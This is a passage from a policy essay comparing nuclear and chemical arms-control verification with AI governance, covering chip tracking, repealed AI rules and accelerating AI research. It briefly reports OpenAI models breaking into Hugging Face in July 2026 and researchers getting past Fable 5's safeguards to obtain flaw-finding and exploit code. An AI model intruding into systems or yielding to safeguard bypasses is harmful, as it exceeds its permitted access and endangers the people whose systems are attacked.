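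Fissile material, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, is a good target for rules because its physical properties keep it recognizable and tied to the danger of nuclear weapons. Richard Hooper, an IAEA official writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1997), points out that weapons material does not exist in nature, so a country has to produce it through definable steps such as mining, enrichment and reprocessing. IAEA staff and outside experts have catalogued every known way to carry out each step, along with the equipment, skills and traces that would reveal it. New technology can make a step cheaper or easier to hide, but nobody has found a way to build a nuclear bomb without fissile material.

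### The dispute over eight kilograms

The quantities are less certain than the physics. In 1994 Cochran and Paine, two researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut them about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) argued that bomb designers no longer needed as much material as the official figures implied. The Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20 kilotons of TNT. The same design with 3 kg would have yielded about 1 kiloton, and a more advanced design could do that with 1 kg. American designers had tested such bombs in 1951, and Cochran and Paine thought the key techniques had since become available in public sources.

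They illustrated the effect with a hypothetical factory that makes plutonium fuel. About 15 kg gets stuck in the equipment each year, and the operator can measure it to within 10%. After five years, 75 kg has built up and the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, close to the official quantity, so inspectors start to worry. If the official quantity were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and inspectors would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out four years sooner.

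An IAEA spokesman conceded that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high. He said that member states set the figures, and that lowering them could easily double the $68 million the agency spent on inspections each year. In a more guarded formal reply, the agency said repeated reviews had found too little reason for a change once costs and access to weapons technology were considered. Carson Mark, a former head of bomb design at Los Alamos, also opposed lowering the figures because he doubted that terrorists could build the more efficient designs.

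Moore (2025) confirms in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the IAEA still uses the figures. He notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and that if the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. The choice of number is therefore a political question among the countries that pay for inspections.

Cochran and Paine were probably right that 8 kg is too high, but their own estimates also show that designers had little room to improve. For an explosion of a given size, the most advanced technology in their table still needs a third to a half as much plutonium as Nagasaki-level technology. (The table leaves out weapons that also use fusion.) The rest of the eightfold cut comes from counting smaller explosions and dropping the allowance for manufacturing losses. A benchmark can last through decades of progress if that progress can change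 the correct value by only a factor of two or three.

### Centrifuges and Iraq

Even with a stable target, the IAEA has had to change how it inspects, partly because of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Operators connect many centrifuges in groups called cascades. A plant built to make reactor fuel can also make weapons material if its operator rearranges the cascades. To rule this out, inspectors wanted to enter the cascade halls, but the owners wanted to keep their designs secret.

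The IAEA had never safeguarded an enrichment plant when the first ones came under its agreements. In an oral history published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, a former official recalls that staff at the Dutch plant in Almelo refused to let inspectors in. From outside the halls, inspectors could not tell whether the plant was enriching uranium beyond the level it had declared. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker 2017) reports that such disputes delayed a standard inspection method for more than a decade.

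The project that ended the delay began in November 1980 and brought together the IAEA, its European counterpart Euratom and six countries with centrifuge technology: Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) describes the compromise they reached after two and a half years. Inspectors may enter the cascade halls without warning, but only a limited number of times. Inside, they take a measurement that shows only whether the gas is below 20% uranium-235, as *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* explains. Inspectors get the information they need while learning little about how the machines work.

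A few surprise visits a year might come too late at modern plants. Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculated that an operator who rearranged one-eighth of a large commercial plant could produce 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable uranium a month, so they recommend instruments that monitor the plant continuously.

A bigger gap became clear in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered a large secret weapons program that years of routine inspections had almost entirely missed (Kerr and Nikitin 2017). Those inspections had covered the sites that Iraq declared. The IAEA could assess whether a declaration was correct but not whether it was complete (Carnegie Endowment 2012), so its accounts could balance while a country enriched uranium at an undeclared site.

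The IAEA could fix some of this under its existing powers. In 1995 it began making more unannounced visits and taking environmental samples, because nuclear work leaves traces that laboratories can identify. Other changes needed new legal authority, which countries negotiated as the Additional Protocol and approved in May 1997, six years after the discovery in Iraq. The Protocol gives inspectors information about a country's whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and access to every building on a nuclear site. It also lets them take samples at undeclared locations.

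Each country decides whether to accept the Protocol. By March 2023 it was in force in 141 countries, according to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*. The agency applied safeguards in 190 countries in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. About a quarter of those countries therefore still had only the older arrangements a generation after Iraq. Hooper adds that even the new methods can't prove that a country has no secret program. Inspectors can only report that they looked widely and found no sign of one.

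### Counting launchers while warheads multiplied

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) lists 1,054 launchers on land for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950, if they retired older launchers in exchange. Each country could count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors.

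The launchers changed slowly, and the two sides agreed not to enlarge their silos by more than 10 to 15%. But the agreement allowed them to modernize the missiles inside. The United States had been testing missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, since 1968. The warheads became known as multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). The Naval Submarine League dates the first deployments to 1970 for the land-based Minuteman III, with 3 warheads, and 1971 for the submarine-based Poseidon, with up to 10.

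The next table divides warhead counts from Historical Statistics of the United States by the 1,710 launchers the country had in 1972.

| Year | US warheads for land- and submarine-based missiles | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2,936 | 1.7 |
| 1972, agreement signed | 5,002 | 2.9 |
| 1977, five-year term ends | 7,728 | 4.5 |

Counts from the time differ somewhat. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) quotes a White House official who put the American total at about 5,900 in June 1972, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) confirms that SALT I did not limit MIRVs.

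The negotiators had foreseen this. Kieninger's title comes from Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, who warned in 1969 that the arms race would shift to weapons left out of an agreement. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to keep MIRVs because they expected the American lead to last. Kissinger later wrote in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time, that multiple warheads had doomed the SALT approach, since a country that struck first could destroy several enemy missiles with each of its own. He also blamed the Soviet Union for ignoring American hints about a ban.

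On the same day, the two countries signed a treaty on missile defenses that dealt with new technology more carefully. They agreed that if anyone created defenses "based on other physical principles", they would discuss specific limits on them. They promised only to talk, but a new invention would not automatically fall outside the agreement.

Later agreements moved closer to counting warheads. In 1974 the two leaders agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could have multiple warheads (MIRVs) (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*). SALT II, which never took legal effect, also capped the number of warheads on existing types of land-based missile (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). By 1979 the United States had fitted MIRVs to 496 of its 656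 submarine launchers (Federation of American Scientists, *Statement of Data on the Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979).

START, signed in 1991, limited warheads by assigning a set number of them to each type of missile. New START, which followed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on the missiles. Under its rules, the United States reported 1,538 warheads on 762 missiles and bombers in September 2015 (*United States nuclear forces, 2016* (2016)). Satellites can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so both treaties let inspectors visit bases to check. Counting actual warheads tied the limit more closely to the danger, but it required more intrusive inspections.

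### A ban that doesn't depend on a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines what it bans differently from what inspectors routinely check. The ban covers all toxic chemicals, including newly invented ones, and the ingredients for making them. It exempts chemicals intended for permitted purposes such as industry, farming, medicine or research, as long as their types and amounts fit those purposes. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb.

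Inspectors can't check intentions at every chemical factory, so the Convention also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that countries must declare and let inspectors check. These lists can become outdated. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. Novichoks were not on the lists. The member countries added them in November 2019, and this first change to the lists since the Convention began took effect in June 2020.

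The attack already violated the Convention, because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. The gap affected inspections, since a laboratory could hold small amounts of a Novichok for permitted research without the special declarations that listed nerve agents require. Countries could close it fairly quickly because the Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its lists, which doesn't require each country to ratify them.

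Governments could in the same way ban building or using AI for particular purposes, such as attacking power grids. Such a ban would stay relevant longer than any benchmark, but it would work only against deliberate misuse. Nobody at OpenAI intended its models to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a rule about purposes would not have applied. Governments would also need to impose duties of care to address dangers that come from developers' mistakes.

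### How AI chips compare

Proposals for AI treaties often treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material. The comparison works better for some features than for others.

| | Fissile material | Missile launchers | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Enriched uranium and separated plutonium | Silos and missile submarines | Leading chips, which few companies can make |
| What outsiders can count | Kilograms, with inspectors on site | Launchers, by satellite | Chips, with inspectors or sales records |
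| How fast the yield per unit rises | Two- to threefold in total for a given explosion | About 15% a year (US warheads per launcher, 1970–1977) | Roughly threefold a year or more, from better algorithms alone |

Chips are scarce because they are hard to manufacture. Governments can use this scarcity for now, but competitors may eventually acquire the know-how and investment needed to make chips themselves. The scarcity of bomb material has a firmer basis because everyone has to start with the same ores.

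Chips are in one way easier to count than plutonium, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, while some plutonium gets stuck in a plant's pipes. But counting chips doesn't reveal what they computed. A training run also leaves no dust for inspectors to collect, as nuclear work can, so a secret run would be harder to prove afterwards. And as Iraq showed, an accurate count at declared sites is of little use if there are undeclared ones.

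Operators can also switch chips to a forbidden use quickly, moving a data center from serving customers to training a model within days. Turning low-enriched uranium into bomb parts takes months, so inspectors can wait longer between visits. By the IAEA's logic, chips would belong in the most closely watched category, together with plutonium metal.

The yield per unit is the weakest point. On the assumptions used earlier for large sites, about 20,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. Suppose a treaty set its "significant quantity" at 20,000 of these chips because training a dangerous model took 10^26 operations. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, about 740 of the same chips would be enough to train such a model three years later. An eightfold error, the size that Cochran and Paine complained about, would build up in less than two years.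 SALT I lost much of its value even though warheads per launcher grew by only about 15% a year.

A trained model also differs from a bomb in that people can copy it. Once its owner publishes the weights, inspectors cannot seize it as they can seize plutonium.

### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Some of the best-known supporters of the analogy have been AI developers. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced projects, and that tracking computing power and energy use could help. Guterres spoke favorably of the idea a month later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls for governments to track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium.

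Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes more cautiously that with enough preparation, inspectors of large AI projects would face problems no harder than those nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparation would include developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up an incomplete inspection system early so that governments could expand it quickly. The centrifuge agreement supports the idea that inspections can protect secrets, because its yes-or-no measurement let competitors admit inspectors to halls full of valuable technology. An equivalent test for AI would be harder to design, since it would have to show what a chip had been computing rather than measure a gas.

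Critics doubt both the danger and the method. Afina and Lewis (2023) of Chatham House, in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, objected that fears of an existential threat from AI were unproven. The incidents of 2026 make serious harm less speculative, but governments still have no example like Hiroshima of what they are trying to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that monitoring data centers becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. The comparison with plutonium supports this argument for any fixed capability. Cheaper training is less of a problem for a treaty about the most advanced models, because their developers keep using more chips even as each chip achieves more.

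Countries have also been slow to fix gaps in nuclear safeguards. They took more than a decade to agree on how to inspect centrifuge plants, and six years to give inspectors new powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program. During those delays, bomb designers could do little to reduce the amount of plutonium they needed, because it was already close to the physical minimum. In AI, if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the computing needed for a given capability would fall more than 700-fold during a six-year delay.

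## Whether politics or technology has made AI rules obsolete

Nuclear inspectors have kept the same main figures for about half a century, partly because governments left them alone. By contrast, between September 2024 and July 2026, politicians in the United States, Canada and the European Union vetoed, revoked, abandoned, replaced or postponed seven prominent AI rules. Companies already had to comply with only one of the seven, President Biden's 2023 executive order.

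This record is the best evidence for people who blame politics. They can argue that in most of these cases governments stopped wanting the rule, though no new model had made it unworkable. If so, lawmakers who look for slow-changing features of AI are working on the wrong problem, because a legislature can repeal a rule about data centers as easily as a rule about benchmarks.

### Ten rules and policies that ended or changed

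The table lists those seven rules and three further changes from 2026. "Political" covers elections, lobbying, failed negotiations and slow administration. "Technical" means a change in AI prompted the decision. The starting date is when a rule was signed or entered into force, or when it was introduced if it never became law.

| Rule or policy | Start | End or change | Months | Main stated reason | Cause |
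|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | June 2022 | Lapsed, January 2025 | 31 | Parliament's session ended | Political |
| EU AI Liability Directive | September 2022 | Withdrawal announced, February 2025 | 28 | No agreement in sight | Political |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked, January 2025 | 15 | Hindered innovation | Political |
| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | 8 | Ignored smaller models that might be dangerous | Mixed |
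| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | Replaced, May 2026 | 24 | Too complex and burdensome | Political |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | August 2024 | Postponed, July 2026 | 24 | Standards and national authorities were late | Political |
| EU AI Act, list of banned practices | August 2024 | Extended, July 2026 | 24 | Spread of tools that make fake intimate images | Technical |
| US AI diffusion rule | January 2025 | Rescission announced, May 2025 | 4 | Burdened companies and strained relations with other countries | Political |
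| US policy of not reviewing new models | January 2025 | Changed, June 2026 | 16 | Hacking ability of new models | Mixed |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models | June 12, 2026 | Lifted, June 30, 2026 | Under 1 | Anthropic made security commitments | Mixed |

Executive Order 14110 is the clearest case of politics ending an AI rule. Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal it. The outgoing Biden administration also issued the diffusion rule, which limited exports of AI chips and the weights of the most advanced models. Two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

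Canada's bill lapsed when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended at his request. The EU's directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The European Commission dropped it because it saw no prospect of agreement between member states and the European Parliament.

Colorado's law covered AI used in important decisions, such as hiring or school admissions. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and attempts to amend it in 2025 failed. Legislators moved its starting date from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, and the state's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law drops the requirements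 for risk management and impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when software materially influences such a decision, explain unfavorable outcomes, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Legislators therefore removed the heaviest duties but kept the law applying to much the same uses of AI.

The veto of SB 1047 is harder to classify as political or technical. Governor Gavin Newsom's objection was technical: the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The release of o1-mini two weeks earlier supported this. But technology companies had also lobbied hard against the bill, and a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. His objection was sound, but it probably did not decide the veto.

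### The EU's postponement

The EU's high-risk duties apply to AI used for purposes such as sorting job applications, grading exams or assessing loans. They were due to start on August 2, 2026. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, Euronews (2025) reported. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on July 27, six days before the original start date.

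Systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them must now comply by December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as lifts or toys, has until August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. EU lawmakers said the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. They kept the duties and did not argue that changes in AI had made them obsolete.

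In the same regulation, lawmakers did respond to a change in AI. They banned systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. They cited "technological and societal developments" since 2024, above all the spread of "nudification" apps. A provider also breaks the ban if its general-purpose system foreseeably produces such images and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Those precautions should match the state of the art, a standard similar to the one in the EU's Code of Practice.

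The EU took about eight months from proposal to law to postpone one set of duties and add two bans. This is fast for the EU, and suggests that its legislators can fix a rule within about one model generation when they agree on what to do. Amending a treaty with many more members would probably take longer.

### Why the Trump administration changed course in 2026

In the United States, a technical surprise changed policy while the same president was in office. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* describes the Trump administration's approach to AI until spring 2026 as generally "hands-off." In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed officials. The company considered the model so disruptive that it let only a handful of organizations use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model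 for general use* (2026).

Less than two months later, on June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up the classified measurement of hacking ability described earlier and directed officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models. The 30-day review comes before a model goes to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The order also rules out using the relevant section to require a license or approval for new models.

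Trump took up the issue because of Mythos, but politics determined how strict the order would be. In May he had canceled a stricter version because he thought it could hurt American competitiveness. According to Axios, David Sacks and an official at the National Economic Council pushed for the clause against licensing, while others in the discussions wanted the review to be mandatory.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both. American export law can apply to foreigners inside the country, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time,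 so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the report revealed no new hacking ability, and officials were reacting to a weakness in the safeguards and to fear of what Mythos could do.

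Fortune (2026) reported that the department let a small group of organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

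One government acted quickly enough to count against a simple version of the pacing objection. It wrote an order within two months of a surprise, then imposed and lifted a worldwide restriction within three weeks. But it could move that fast because a few officials could decide alone, without a published standard. Other countries had no say, even though their citizens lost access overnight.

### The charge of de facto licensing

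Officials said in early August that they had finished the voluntary framework, but they did not publish it. The June order required only the benchmarking process to be classified. Asked about the rest, an official said, "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published (Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, listed the open questions in Lawfare. One was whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). Such a restriction would matter a great deal to a testing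 institution such as Britain's.

Conner had already argued, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the administration was running a licensing system without calling it one. He points to what happened after the controls on Anthropic. On June 26 OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly, and said the government had asked it to. In July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner thinks the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer.

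Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". He expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. The charge is more credible because critics who usually disagree about regulation agree on it.

Still, a developer that releases a model without a review breaks no rule in the June order. WilmerHale wrote on the day of the signing, before the export controls, that companies kept control over when to release their models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, note that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but warn that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to other developers' models.

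"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July. Each held back a model it had been ready to offer widely until officials were satisfied. Two cases in a month do not show that the practice has become permanent, and outsiders can't check because the framework is unpublished. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He worries more about who controls the power, because the administration had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February. If officials were partly retaliating over that dispute, politics played a larger role in the case than "mixed" implies.

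The framework may also have a gap that will grow with time. It reportedly covers only closed models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed ones within months, so reviewing closed models delays the spread of a dangerous ability more than it prevents it.

### The midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to an Associated Press count cited by Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) writes that AI doesn't seem to have decided many votes, but that he sees strong AI legislation as much more likely now.

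Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the president can still veto federal bills. Hashim wrote the morning after the election that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats. Most bills also need 60 senators to end debate. The next Congress can therefore investigate the unpublished framework more easily than replace it.

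Voters also passed more than 30 local and state measures to restrict data centers. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity. A sudden political change can therefore affect even buildings that take years to plan.

### Whether the abandoned rules would still fit

If governments drop an AI rule after 15 months, we can't learn from it how well it would have worked after 60. So although politics seems to end the rules in the table and technology rarely does, the table may understate technology's effect. For each abandoned rule, it helps to ask whether it would suit the models of late 2026.

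Some parts of Executive Order 14110 would have held up better than others. It required developers to report the results of their safety tests and how they protected their models' weights. It specifically addressed models that could find and exploit software flaws by themselves, the ability that alarmed the government about Mythos. If Anthropic trained Mythos with more than 10^26 FLOP, as seems likely, the order would have required it to report the model's test results. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the tasks in Trump's 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. Sixteen months after revoking Biden's order, the government was bringing part of it back on a voluntary basis.

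The order's reporting thresholds held up less well. The one for models would have missed DeepSeek and Moonshot. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. Far more sites are that large now than in 2024, though still few enough for officials to read the reports. The Commerce Department had the power to update both thresholds.

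The diffusion rule would have aged worse. It limited most countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. That limit equaled more than 60% of the computing power at the world's largest site in August 2024 but only about 3% at the largest site in November 2026, so it would have become far stricter relative to the industry than its drafters intended. Better algorithms would also have let each country do more with the same chips, making the limit less effective at keeping any given capability out of reach. SB 1047's duties might have lasted, but its threshold was already missing small reasoning models when Newsom vetoed the bill.

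Canada's government introduced its AI bill five months before ChatGPT came out. In November 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments to cover general-purpose AI. The bill later failed for political reasons, but by then the government had already had to propose changes because the technology had changed.

The remaining three would probably still fit. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk duties depend on what people use AI for, and companies still use it to sort job applicants, whether the software is a simple scoring program or an agent built on a frontier model. It may be harder to say who is responsible for an agent, but the decision about the applicant is the same. The EU's liability directive concerned how a victim could prove fault in court, which doesn't depend on how developers train models. But these rules covered everyday harms and would have done little about a model that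 can break into a computer network.

Technology had begun to make four of the seven rules outdated before or soon after politics ended them, mainly by making the conditions that triggered them less effective. The other three, which would have lasted best, mentioned neither compute nor chips, but politics stopped or delayed them anyway. Basing the first four on features of AI that change slowly would have kept them from becoming outdated, but would not have protected any of the seven from repeal.

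### What the coding leaves out

Several of these seven cases have the same cause, so they are not all independent. The 2024 presidential election ended both Executive Order 14110 and the diffusion rule. The EU dropped its liability directive and postponed the high-risk duties as part of the same campaign to simplify its laws. The list also includes only rules that failed, so it can't be used to estimate how long AI rules usually last. None of the seven survived unchanged for 3.4 years, KEI's average wait for a treaty to enter into force, but the result might be quite different if the list included successful rules.

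Politicians' stated reasons can also hide a technical cause. Trump worried about competitiveness partly because AI was improving quickly and he did not want the US to fall behind China. Standards for the EU's duties may have been late because the committees were slow, or because AI kept changing while they wrote. The regulation cites the delay without explaining it, so classifying the case as political is a judgment that more evidence could overturn.

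The table is also more likely to record a political ending than a technical one, because a president revokes an order on a specific date, while a compute threshold that becomes less useful as algorithms improve has no such date. The California and EU thresholds are both still in force, and neither counts as a technical failure in the table because no government has changed them.

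## Whether AI-automated research would make slow-moving targets change fast

So far, politics has usually ended AI rules before changes in the technology could make them obsolete. Some people expect this to change soon, because companies are starting to automate AI research. They think the targets that seem to move slowly do so only because people do the work of changing them. Engineers take months to devise and test a better training method, and a company that wants more engineers has to find and hire them. If AI systems did that work, one year might bring as much change as five or ten years do now. The record from 2023 to 2026 would then be a poor guide, because it comes from the last years in which people did most of the research.

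This view also implies a deadline. If AI can do nearly all AI research by the end of 2027, a treaty signed today would probably come too late, even with better targets, because KEI's average wait of 3.4 years would last until spring 2030.

### The feedback loop

The loop starts when AI systems help a company find a better training method. The company uses it to train a model that is better at research or needs less computing power to run, so the same chips now do more research. This helps the company find the next improvement sooner, but that improvement is usually harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Progress speeds up only if the amount of research the models can do grows faster than the amount each new improvement takes.

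One number, r, expresses this condition. It is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and each doubling of efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research a month. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. In this example the first doubling takes a year:

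| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With r = 2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 41 months, so some other limit would have to take over before then.

Even if r is below 1, automation could make AI progress much faster than it is today. Davidson (2026) makes this point in *Updates from METR report*, where he also argues that the evidence on whether progress would keep accelerating "could still go either way". Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research group that studies the case in which it does, which he calls an intelligence explosion.

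### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before post-training. "Perplexity" is the same measure on a different scale. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures on November 22, 2026. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he accepts that they show competitors where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures matters more.

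The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, loss falls as much in five months as it previously did in three years.

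In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, partly due to AI, could come as early as 2027. But the loss figures don't show who or what caused the recent improvement. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of human research to its models all at once.

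The measurements also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits the test sample is small, and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He adds that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it. He also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from post-training, which loss does not measure. GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss, yet Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

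Two broader capability indexes show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain this gap, METR suggested on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use extra output, but called this a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss data are therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's pre-training improved very quickly, but weak evidence that AI-automated research was the reason.

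### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In a separate study, METR looked directly at how much AI was speeding up research. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main statistical estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

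*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this reasoning.

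AI progress has sped up before for reasons other than AI-automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared, when AI agents could do little research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), another LessWrong thread, by a pseudonymous author, argues that OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the same one-time gain from reasoning training, a year later. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI now matters more.

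Still, AI probably speeds up Anthropic's research somewhat. The company reported that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026) argued in METR's *Notes* in July that this plausibly makes each researcher more than twice as productive. The gain gets smaller at each step from code to productivity to better models, as one would expect if research also needs things that AI can't yet supply.

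### Forecasts for 2027 and later

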